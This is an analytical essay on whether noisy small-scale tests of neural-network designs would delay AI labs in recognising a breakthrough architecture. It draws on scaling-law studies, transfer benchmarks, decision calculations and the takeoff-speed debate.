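# Whether noisy small-scale testing would delay recognition of a breakthrough AI architecture

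## How new designs are tested, and how small tests mislead

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by having the network predict text over and over. The network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the way they connect, as distinct from its size and its data. Nearly all large language models use some version of the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Researchers constantly propose changes to it, but a full-size training run costs far too much to do for every proposal. AI laboratories therefore try new designs on small models first and give more computing power to the designs that do well.

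Many designs that win small trials bring no gain in the largest models. Laboratories might therefore be slow to recognize an architecture that really would make large models much better, and the delay could make AI progress smoother or more abrupt. One reassuring possibility is that laboratories, having learned to distrust small wins, would scale up even a real breakthrough slowly, so there would be no capability jump (a rise in the best available capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period). But rich laboratories may be able to tell real gains from false ones quickly. A design whose advantage shows only in large models might also go unnoticed for years and then spread all at once.

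### What a small test measures

Researchers usually compare designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower is better. Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The most common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

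where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E a floor that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β constants that researchers fit to a set of runs. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is about 6 × N × D. If a laboratory divides its compute C between parameters and data in the best way, the formula reduces to L − E = k / C^γ, with γ = αβ / (α + β).

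The simplest measure of a new design's value is an efficiency multiplier, m, which is how many times as much compute the old design needs to reach the same loss. If the two designs share the same floor and the same exponent γ and differ only in k, then m is the same at every scale, and a small test correctly measures the gain for a large model. If the exponents differ, the gain depends on scale, because m is proportional to C raised to the power (γ_new / γ_old − 1). Even a small difference in exponents can erase an advantage. For example, if a hypothetical design has m = 1.4 at the scale of the test and an exponent 5% smaller than the old design's, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies m by about 0.89, and the advantage is gone after a thousandfold increase.

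A small test uses far less compute than a frontier run, a training run at about the largest amount of compute any laboratory uses at the time. When data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Small-scale screening, the testing of a design on models far smaller than a frontier run to decide whether it deserves more compute, therefore takes very little compute per design. Laboratories usually compromise by using a scaling ladder, a series of tests of the same design at increasing scale, in which they run each test only after the design has passed the previous one.

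Fitting a scaling law to the smallest models and extrapolating to the largest would take even less compute. Lourie and colleagues tried this with several independent sets of 128 runs, at sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales. Comparing designs at very large scale ultimately means comparing the floors of their curves, E, and the estimates of E varied wildly from one set of runs to the next.

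### Publication, recognition and adoption

A design is published when a paper or code appears, recognized when a laboratory believes in it enough to commit a frontier run to it, and adopted when one laboratory or most of them use it in frontier runs. These events can be years apart, and an argument about "delay" may concern any of the gaps between them.

Muon illustrates the difference between recognition and adoption, although it is an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) and not an architecture. Jordan and colleagues released it in 2024. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of large models had mostly stayed with the standard optimizer, AdamW, with the notable exception of Kimi K2's developer, which used a variant of Muon. So one developer had recognised Muon within about a year, but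 most had not adopted it. Recognition is also hard for outsiders to see, because a laboratory need not announce which designs it believes in and may never publish the ones it invents.

### How gains fail to carry over

Non-transfer occurs when a gain measured at small scale shrinks, vanishes or reverses at large scale. The best-known evidence for it is partly evidence of a simpler problem, that many published gains disappear when a different laboratory tests them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, and with few exceptions each variant matched it in either parameter count or number of operations. They kept the training settings fixed and tested the trained models on language understanding, summarization,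 question answering and translation.

Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. The baseline finished training at a loss of 1.838. The Evolved Transformer, the product of an automated search over designs, finished at 1.863, and the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly, at 2.053. The changes that did help were mostly minor (a gated activation function called SwiGLU reached 1.789), added parameters, slowed the model down, or came from inventors who had worked in the codebase the team used. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its implementations. All six who replied confirmed them. The tests used a single model size, so new code, fixed settings and different tasks were enough to make the gains disappear.

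In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models, covering ten architectures and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain Transformer was not the best at every size, but its loss improved fastest with compute. Performer is designed to reduce the compute needed on long texts for attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates each token to the others. Its pretraining perplexity measure improved by only 2.7% between the base and large sizes, compared with 8.4% for the Transformer. Some rankings reversed with scale. The scores below are on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. GLU is a Transformer with a gated layer much like SwiGLU.

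| Size (parameters of the plain Transformer) | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer | GLU-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Small (60 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Base (223 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Large (738 million) | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The Evolved Transformer would have passed a test at either of the two smallest sizes, but it trails at every larger size. Small-scale screening could therefore have produced a false alarm, meaning a design that passes the screening but brings no gain in a frontier run. A laboratory that had run its decisive test of GLU at the large size would have seen a deficit of four points and dropped the design, although GLU leads at the other four sizes and its pretraining loss at the large size was better than the plain Transformer's (1.56 against 1.61). The deficit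 came from a single run at one size, which is weak evidence in either direction, and gated layers of this family later became a standard part of language models.

Wen and colleagues studied optimizers, which laboratories screen in much the same way as architectures. Published papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. The team compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one's settings separately. They measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new optimizer had used. No optimizer achieved a speed-up above 1.4. The best speed-ups fell from about 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion, where the remaining gain in loss no longer showed up in benchmark scores. The team's fitted scaling law predicts that Muon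 would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

That shrinkage is uncertain because the 7-billion figure is an extrapolation of a kind that can easily go wrong. At a fixed model size, the advantage of Muon's family of optimizers grew with the amount of data, and the Kimi K2 developers chose a Muon variant for a model far larger than any in the comparison. Another careful benchmark, run at the same time by Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently and placed two others above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates.

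*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart for architectures. It tested 19 newer modifications on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using one shared training recipe and 12 benchmarks. Six modifications scored better than the baseline, but only two of those improvements remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of designs tested. One of the two, HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep the network's internal signals in a workable range, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

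Among the designs that finished training at 3 billion parameters, all seven promising modifications still beat the baseline, and two that had done badly at 1.2 billion did badly again. But the order of the seven changed. The top scorer at 1.2 billion came sixth, and a combination that had ranked seventh, with a gain too small to distinguish from chance, came first. So the smaller test was a fair guide to whether a design helps but a poor guide to which design helps most. Even the finding that all seven help depends on a single baseline run at 3 billion, and if that run happened to score low, all seven would look better than they are. The increase from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters is also small compared with the increase still needed to reach the size of a frontier run.

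Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, found a similar pattern among seven more efficient replacements for attention. They call the overall ranking stable, but xLSTM ranked first at 140 million and 360 million parameters, while Gated DeltaNet ranked first at 1.7 billion. They converted existing Transformers instead of training from scratch, so the result applies only loosely to new designs.

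### Noise, unfair tuning and gains that change with scale

Three different faults can produce a misleading small test, and they respond to different remedies.

Random noise is the variation between otherwise identical training runs. Each run starts from random parameter values and reads its data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Benchmarks with few questions add more variation. Fedus and colleagues ran each model five times for an eighth of the full training and found a standard deviation of 0.005 in the baseline's loss. SwiGLU's lead of 0.055 at that stage far exceeds this noise, but the 0.003 lead of another activation function, GeLU, could easily be luck. At 1.2 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points in average benchmark accuracy, and they treat any claimed gain below half a point as indistinguishable from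 seed variance. Many published gains are about that size. Noise also does more harm when many people are searching for better designs. If they test 19 worthless designs at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks like a winner is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Averaging repeated runs divides the error by the square root of the number of runs, but it requires more compute.

Unfair tuning biases a comparison, and averaging does not remove the bias. Every training run has settings that someone must choose by hand, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. An inventor who tunes the new design carefully but takes the old one's settings from an earlier paper will measure a gain that comes from the tuning. Many optimizer papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues showed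 that, on a model of 100 million parameters, a better learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the speed-ups the papers had claimed.

The bias is also worst in the smallest models. Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings per size, their small models showed no usable scaling law, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. The obvious remedy is to tune both designs heavily, but only some researchers can afford the computing.

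How much of the 2021 result comes from tuning is disputed. Fedus and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special settings, and that if settings were the problem, at least a few of the many designs would have happened to suit the ones used. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same stage. This is decent evidence, but only about one design. The argument that some designs would have suited the settings by chance is weaker, because years of work had fitted those settings to the plain Transformer and its near relatives, which gave other designs less chance of suiting them. That bias could also explain why changes native to the codebase did well.

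The remaining fault is a scale-dependent gain, an efficiency multiplier that changes with the amount of training compute. A small test with many seeds and equal tuning can measure the gain accurately at its own scale and still give the wrong answer about a large model. The gain can shrink with scale, as the Evolved Transformer's seems to, or it can grow, so that screening rejects a design that would have worked well in a large model. Research is divided on how common either is, and *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reviews work on both sides. On one side, building the right symmetries into neural networks that model forces between atoms changed their scaling exponents. On the other, Volkova and colleagues got steadier predictions for optimizers by assuming that all of them share AdamW's exponents and differ only by a constant factor in resources. Under that assumption, a speed-up would not shrink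 with scale.

It is hard to separate the effects of model size from those of poor tuning. HybridNorm's collapse at 3 billion parameters looks like an effect of scale, and part of the design is known to let signals grow as layers are stacked. But Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe at both sizes, and concede that different settings might have prevented the collapse. The rankings in Tay and colleagues are ambiguous for the same reason. They used a single training recipe for nearly everything, and warn that they scaled their largest Switch Transformer, a design that uses only part of its parameters for each token, in a "pretty sub-optimal way". Of the studies here, the optimizer comparison separates the two effects best. Careful tuning reduced the figure from a claimed 2 to a measured 1.4 at most, and it then fell to 1.1 as model size increased.

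My reading of these studies would be too gloomy about new designs if it stopped there, because the evidence is lopsided.

These studies all start from designs that someone had already judged promising and measure how many disappoint. They can't count missed breakthroughs, meaning designs that fail small-scale screening but would have brought a large gain in a frontier run, because nobody tries a failed design in a frontier run.

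### What repeated tests can filter

This example uses invented numbers to show how a series of imperfect tests filters proposed designs. Of 1,000 designs, 10 are real breakthroughs. Each test passes 80% of the breakthroughs and 10% of the rest, and only designs that pass go on to the next test.

| Tests passed | Real breakthroughs left | Other designs left | Share of survivors that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
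| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 84% |

It is reasonable to distrust a design that has passed only one test, because more than nine in ten such designs are false alarms, even though the test is right about most designs. Real breakthroughs pass each test 80% of the time and other designs pass 10% of the time, so each further pass multiplies the odds that a design is a real breakthrough by eight. A design that passes three tests is probably real, but about half of the real breakthroughs will have been rejected by then.

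All of this assumes that errors are independent, so a poor design that passed one test by luck is no more likely than any other poor design to pass the next. That is true of random noise if each test uses fresh seeds, but not of unfair tuning or scale-dependent gains. Suppose that half of the 99 false winners of the first test passed for a reason that repeats, such as a badly tuned baseline that every later test reuses. About 50 poor designs then pass every time. The share of survivors that are real reaches 11% after two tests and falls back to 9% after three, because each test eliminates some of the real designs but none of those 50 poor ones.

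Repeated errors also change how many breakthroughs are lost. If the same two fail every small test because their gains appear only in larger models, and the other eight always pass, three tests reject two breakthroughs instead of five. But more small tests will not recover those two. Someone has to pay to test them in a larger model, even though their small-test results do not yet justify the expense.

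## The case that distrust slows adoption and softens jumps

If most small wins come to nothing, laboratories have good reason to doubt the next one, and their doubt might protect everyone else from sudden change. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Most designs that win in small tests bring no gain in a frontier run.
2. Laboratories know this and discount small wins.
3. A laboratory that discounts small wins will scale a promising design up in stages before it bets a frontier run on it.
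4. The stages take time and produce models of intermediate ability.
5. The best available capability therefore rises in steps, and rival laboratories and governments have time to notice.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place, so this section reconstructs it from the views of engineers who compare architectures, analysts of investment in computing, and participants in a long debate over whether AI will advance gradually or in a leap. Some parts have much better evidence than others.

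### How much laboratories discount small wins

The high failure rate is well documented, at least for published designs. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 modifications, almost all of which had been published with claims that they beat a standard Transformer. At 1.2 billion parameters, seven scored about the same as the baseline and six worse. The team chose the modifications by hand to cover different kinds of change, so 13 failures in 19 is not an estimate of the failure rate for designs in general. It may also be a poor guide to a laboratory's own unpublished ideas.

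There is less evidence that laboratories discount small wins accordingly. In their 2021 comparison, Narang, Fedus and colleagues tried to explain why practitioners had adopted so few of the published changes, and noted that the ones that do catch on tend to help reliably across many tasks. Lourie and colleagues, of Meta and New York University, write that researchers learned to distrust small models after finding scaling laws unreliable at small sizes, and concluded that they had to experiment on sizable ones. Experiments now cost more than the final training run when developing a model.

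Laboratories might spend heavily on experiments because they want larger tests before they believe in a design, or because they find many designs promising and test them all quickly. None of these papers describes how a frontier laboratory decided to accept or drop a particular design, so the size of the discount is a guess.

The distrust may also fade. Lourie and colleagues blame most of the trouble with small tests on poor tuning, which is fixable. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, so a laboratory can do hundreds of runs. As a demonstration, Lourie and colleagues tested where to put the normalization layers in a Transformer, a question that had once occupied the field for years. Their small experiments favored putting them before each block as models grow, which is the answer the field had eventually reached. If better methods make small tests trustworthy, laboratories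 will have less reason to wait, and any safety that came from waiting will be lost.

There is also a financial argument for moving in stages. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, points out that a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, with very uncertain returns. It expects investors to prefer tenfold increments and to decide after each one whether to continue. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

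That argument is about how much compute to buy, and it applies only partly to the choice of architecture. Epoch AI adds that it helps to know how an algorithm scales before starting a much larger run or building infrastructure around it, and this holds for new designs too. But the case that matters here is a laboratory running a better design on machines it already owns. It doesn't have to raise money or wait for a data center, so the pressure that makes investors cautious is weakest there.

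### Weaker versions come first

A separate argument for gradual change, from the debate over "takeoff" (the transition from present AI to systems far more capable than people), does not depend on distrust. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. He adds that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would transform the world almost as much. His measurable version of the prediction, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is that the economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

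On this argument, researchers first get a crude version of a new architecture working, one that helps only a little or only on some tasks. They mix it into the existing design, perhaps by replacing some layers of a Transformer, and use the mixture while they improve the new part. By the time a mature version exists, the cruder versions have already raised capabilities. In later online debates, people who expect gradual progress have extended this argument even to designs quite unlike today's language models, because developers could probably still combine the two.

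*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a good example of a weak first version. It studies initialization, the choice of how large a network's random starting parameters should be. This is a training setting more than an architecture, but new architectures probably run into similar obstacles. Smaller starting values lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion, which looks like an ordinary case of a gain that doesn't transfer to larger models. The paper traced the smaller gain to two other parts of the network. Layer normalization rescales signals using a formula that includes a tiny constant, and when the signals become small enough, the constant dominates and hides the difference in starting size. Small starting values also worsened attention's tendency to concentrate on the first token of a text.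 Removing both obstacles restored the gain.

If engineers remove such obstacles one at a time over months, the design improves gradually and nobody sees a jump. But if each of several obstacles is enough to suppress most of the gain, most of it will appear only when engineers remove the last one.

Even an architecture not derived from current models might come into use without a visible jump in performance. New kinds of technology usually start out worse than the old kind, and their developers tinker with them until they can compete. Users switch once the new kind is slightly better, so performance barely changes when they switch. Early cars, for instance, were only a little better than horses.

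Suppose the established architecture becomes three times as efficient every year, while a rival starts at a tenth of its efficiency and improves tenfold every year. The rival catches up after about 1.9 years. A laboratory that switches at that point sees its efficiency grow faster from then on, but without a sudden jump.

This mechanism fits badly with the argument from distrust because it requires laboratories to switch as soon as the new design is marginally better, and a distrustful laboratory will wait for a larger advantage. If the laboratory in the example insists on a threefold advantage, it switches about eleven months later and gains a factor of three at once, equal to a year of progress at the old rate. Someone must also fund the new design during the first two years, when it is worse than the existing one.

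Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap. He grants that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once someone has found the right quantity to graph, but people living through it don't have that graph. The blog illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky also denies that useful cruder versions always exist. There was no slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one, and the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that couldn't.

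The two men also argue about chimpanzees and humans. Human brains have roughly four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, a step about as large as the one from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, but only the later step led to science and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He argues that abilities improve gradually under direct selection but can change very fast without it. AI companies select for usefulness, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will already have made it.

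That is a good reply in general, but small-scale screening is an exception. Laboratories want useful large models, but their screening selects designs that do well in small ones. They therefore don't select directly for a gain that appears only in large models, just as evolution didn't select directly for scientific ability in chimpanzees. By Christiano's own reasoning, such a gain could come abruptly.

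Christiano's position is also less comforting than "slow" suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that even a "slow takeoff" can happen quickly. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double. If it doubled in four years and then in one, his prediction would be correct, but governments would still have had very little time.

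### When betting a full run pays

A laboratory that distrusts a real breakthrough goes without the benefits while it waits. A simple decision rule helps estimate how much distrust makes sense.

Count a frontier run with the old design as worth 1. A frontier run with the new design is worth m, the efficiency multiplier, if the design works, and nothing if it fails. If p is the probability that it works, the bet is worth p × m on average, and it beats the old design whenever

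p > 1 / m

A laboratory should therefore bet on a threefold gain if it thinks the chance of success is above 33%. The threshold falls to 10% for a tenfold gain and 1% for a hundredfold gain. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, a design that had passed a single test had a 7.5% chance of being real, which would justify betting on a fourteenfold gain. So caution is weakest when the promised gain is largest. This weakens the argument that distrust softens jumps, because the largest jumps are the ones people worry about.

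The rule treats a failed run as a total loss, which is often too harsh because the laboratory may still end up with a roughly ordinary model after a false alarm. Some designs do fail completely, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters. But Zhao and colleagues saw each collapse within the first 3,500 steps of training, while their runs at 1.2 billion parameters lasted 44,000 steps, so a laboratory that saw a similar collapse could stop early and save most of its compute. A failure can also do more harm than the loss of the run if a competitor pulls ahead in the meantime. The table gives the probability of success needed under each assumption.

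| Promised gain | Failed run is worth nothing | Failed run is worth 80% of a normal one | Failed run is worth nothing and does further damage worth two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 9% | 60% |
| 10 times | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.2% | 3% |

The assumption that a hundredfold gain is worth a hundred runs is also questionable. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so a laboratory might reasonably value each tenfold increase equally. If a failed bet does as much harm as a tenfold gain does good, the laboratory needs a 50% chance of success to bet on a tenfold gain and a 33% chance to bet on a hundredfold gain. The required chance still falls as the promised gain grows, but much more slowly than if value rose in proportion to the gain.

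A defender of the reassuring argument can also answer that larger claims deserve less belief to begin with. This is clearly right, but its effect depends on how fast belief falls as claims grow. Suppose a laboratory gives a claimed threefold gain a 30% chance of being real, just too little to bet on. If the chance falls in proportion to the size of the claim, it is 9% for a tenfold gain and 0.9% for a hundredfold gain, both still just too little. If it falls with the square of the claim, the chances are 2.7% and 0.03%, and the laboratory becomes more cautious as claims grow. If it falls only with the square root, they are 16% and 5%, and the laboratory should bet on both.

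The historical evidence does not settle which of these is closest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the separate contributions of past improvements to language models. At small scale, a few changes produced most of the gains and many contributed little. Changes used together gained less than the product of their separate effects, and their total effect was limited. A laboratory that saw a tenfold gain from one change in a small test would therefore be right to suspect a mistake first. But the uneven distribution of gains is also a reason to expect that an occasional change will matter far more than the rest.

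A more practical option is for the laboratory to run one more intermediate test before betting on the design or giving it up, since the test would use much less compute than a failed frontier run. Suppose a tenfold gain has a 20% chance of being real, and a test at a tenth of frontier compute would pass 80% of real breakthroughs and 10% of other designs. If a frontier run of the old design is worth 1 and a failed bet is worth 0, betting at once is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. Testing first, and using the old design if the test fails, is worth 2.26 after subtracting the test's compute. The laboratory should therefore run the test, which is good support for the claim that laboratories will scale in stages.

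But the advantage of testing first disappears for the largest promised gains. If a design has a 5% chance of delivering a hundredfold gain, betting on it at once is worth 5, while testing it first and dropping it if it fails is worth about 4.8. Testing first is worth less because the test rejects a fifth of real breakthroughs, and losing a hundredfold gain is much worse than wasting a run. Even after a failed test, the design would have about a 1.2% chance of being real, which is still enough to justify the bet. This test therefore can't change the decision and isn't worth running, though a much more accurate one might be.

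All these calculations also assume the laboratory knows roughly how large the gain might be. If a design's advantage grows with scale, a small test may suggest a multiplier of only 1.1, and nobody will consider risking a frontier run on the design.

### Why slower need not mean softer

The evidence reasonably supports the idea that laboratories would test a new design in stages. The rest of the argument relies on the assumptions that the stages take a long time, that capability rises along with them, and that other people can see this happening.

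Early tests are quick. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters in about 16 hours on one machine with eight chips, and one with 3 billion in about three days on two machines. Only tests close to the size of a frontier run need weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. That year goes into buying chips and building data centers and power plants, which a laboratory can skip if its existing machines are large enough. A long delay would therefore come mostly from hesitation between tests or from waiting for a gap in the schedule of large runs.

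The intermediate models also don't raise the best available capability, because they are too small. Suppose a new design has a constant multiplier of 10, and a laboratory tests it at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of frontier compute. These test models perform like old-design models trained with a hundredth, a tenth and the whole of a frontier run's compute, so even the largest only matches what the laboratory could already do. The full-size run then performs like an old-design run ten times larger than any before it, so the best available capability rises all at once even though the laboratory became confident in stages.

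Sometimes even the laboratory learns little from the stages. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared architectures at 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and found several differences that training at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens "all but hides". The larger setting uses about 60 times as much compute. A laboratory that stopped testing at the smaller setting would have seen little improvement, and most of the gain would have appeared in the next step up. The same research found that specially designed artificial tasks could detect differences between architectures that ordinary training missed, at 100 to 1,000 times lower cost per run. Such tests would help a laboratory anticipate a gain, but they would also give it a reason to skip some stages.

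Outsiders are in a worse position. Astral Codex Ten explains that gradual progress would be valuable because people would see that something dramatic was under way, could study systems slightly below human level, and could involve governments before the situation became desperate. All of that requires systems that outsiders can see or use, so a test model kept inside the laboratory gives them no warning. Even if the laboratory published its results, outsiders who had watched many small-scale wins come to nothing would have good reason to ignore one more.

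Delayed adoption postpones the first full-size run, but it makes the jump smaller only if something else closes part of the gap between the old and new designs in the meantime, such as improvements to the old design or partial use of the new one. Distrust of small tests causes neither, and it may discourage laboratories from using the new design even in part.

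## The case that well-funded laboratories would recognise a breakthrough quickly

The argument from distrust works only if the doubts last. A well-funded laboratory can settle most doubts about a design by testing it again, more carefully or in a larger model, and most of these tests take hours or days. If the gain is large, a few tests may be enough. On this view, unreliable small tests make laboratories miss many minor improvements and waste much compute, but they would delay recognition of a real breakthrough only briefly.

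### How researchers describe the ladder

Few people who build frontier models have publicly explained how they choose among designs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, jointly lead work on Google's Gemini models and discussed their approach in a long February 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Shazeer said that even for brilliant researchers, an idea that seems certain to work has a 2% chance of working. He was still optimistic, because someone who tries a thousand or a million ideas might hit on something amazing. He reckoned that the top laboratories have about a million times as much compute as it took to train the original Transformer.

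Dean said that Google's researchers already use a scaling ladder. They try many ideas at small scale, test the ones that work well at medium scale, move the best into larger experiments, and finally add a group of them together to the recipe for the next model. A small experiment may take an hour or two. Shazeer would like to have an idea in the morning, write the code in a day and get first results in a day, and he thinks this is very achievable at small scale.

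Dean also said it is very helpful to vet 100,000 ideas on a problem at a thousandth of full scale, then scale up the promising ones. He did not claim that Google tests that many. Shazeer had just remarked that everyone seems to want to run experiments at maximum scale, which he called a human problem.

The amount of compute Dean's plan needs depends on what "a thousandth" means. If each test uses a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, 100,000 tests use as much as 100 frontier runs, which is far too much. If each test model has a thousandth of the parameters and sees a thousandth of the data, a test uses a millionth of the compute, and all 100,000 use a tenth of a frontier run. So a laboratory can screen this many ideas only with very small models, and the plan's value depends on how reliably their results predict results at frontier scale.

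Improvements also have to work together. Shazeer said that improvements fail to combine well about half the time, and Dean added that researchers never try to combine most ideas because the first results were too weak. This could be a serious obstacle for a new architecture, since a laboratory has tuned its other methods to the old one. But a large gain can shrink a lot and still be worth having, since a tenfold gain that loses half its value in combination is still a fivefold gain.

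Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Gemini, described a similar cycle on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. Researchers test an idea at successive scales and try to understand what goes wrong. He compared this to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI estimated the final model's performance from a curve through smaller runs. He agreed that for every smooth curve a laboratory publishes, there are others that tail off. He thought compute and good judgment limited progress more than engineering work did, and he guessed that ten times as much compute would make the Gemini program perhaps five times faster. If so, more funding for compute would speed up research, though less than proportionally.

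These were offhand remarks by three people who had all worked on the same company's models, and Douglas said he had mostly worked on running models efficiently rather than on training them. None of them explained how Google came to accept or reject a particular architecture. The interviews are good evidence that the ladder exists and that its lowest steps take little time, but weak evidence about how long a design needs to reach the top.

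### Why noise hides small gains and not large ones

If only 2% of ideas work, a laboratory should doubt any promising result. But a test estimates the efficiency multiplier as well as giving a pass or a fail, and the laboratory should doubt a large estimate much less than a small one, because luck produces large estimates far less often.

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the measured multiplier has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about two-thirds of measurements fall within a factor of 1.26 of the truth. A 1.1-fold gain has a logarithm of 0.04, or 0.4 standard deviations. A tenfold gain that is the same at every scale has a logarithm of 1, or 10 standard deviations. The next table also gives the number of worthless designs, out of 100,000, that would look at least this good by luck. The last column gives the chance that a measured gain of this size is real, starting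 from Shazeer's 2%.

| Measured gain | Standard deviations | Worthless designs that look this good, out of 100,000 | Chance that the gain is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.4 | 34,000 | 2.2% |
| 1.4 times | 1.5 | 7,200 | 5.6% |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 130 | 65% |
| 3 times | 4.8 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| 10 times | 10 | effectively none | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from multiplying the odds of 1 to 49 by exp(z²/2), where z is the gain in standard deviations. This factor is how many times more likely the measurement is if the gain is real than if the design has no gain. It assumes that a design has either exactly the measured gain or none, and that random noise is the only source of error.

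To establish a 1.1-fold gain at three standard deviations, a laboratory would have to repeat the comparison about 53 times. A 1.4-fold gain would require five comparisons, and a twofold gain only one. Most of the published evidence of non-transfer concerns small gains. Wen and colleagues, for example, found no optimizer with a speed-up above 1.4-fold. The long record of disappointing designs is therefore compatible with laboratories being very good at spotting a tenfold gain.

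The error of 0.1 is an assumption, but it is probably not optimistic. In the formula L − E = k / C^γ, dividing a small error in the loss by γ × (L − E) gives the corresponding error in the natural logarithm of compute. With γ = 0.15 and a loss that is 1 above the floor, an error of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier corresponds to an error of about 0.035 in the loss, while a tenfold gain would lower the loss by about 0.29. Narang, Fedus and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.005 between repeated runs of the baseline in their 2021 comparison of changes to the Transformer, so the assumed error is several times larger than the noise they found.

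Unfair tuning is a bigger problem than random noise because repeating the test does not remove it. Wen and colleagues made one common baseline up to twice as fast just by improving its learning rate, so a design that is no real improvement could appear twice as fast as a baseline tuned that badly. But a design that measured ten times faster than that baseline would still be about five times faster than a well-tuned one.

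A laboratory that measured a tenfold gain should next suspect a bug, such as test questions leaked into the training data. It can check for one by having a second team rewrite the code. It can also address poor tuning of the old design by searching widely for better settings. If each small run takes an hour, the computing for both checks could take days. This estimate does not cover a gain that appears only in larger models.

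### What thorough tuning recovers

Unfair tuning is the error that money can most obviously fix, and Lourie and colleagues measured how much searching the fix takes. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to guide their choices, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. They needed to try 256 combinations of settings at each model size to get an accurate law. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. Other choices made less difference to whether a law appeared. For instance, the team got a reasonable law with each of six ways of counting parameters.

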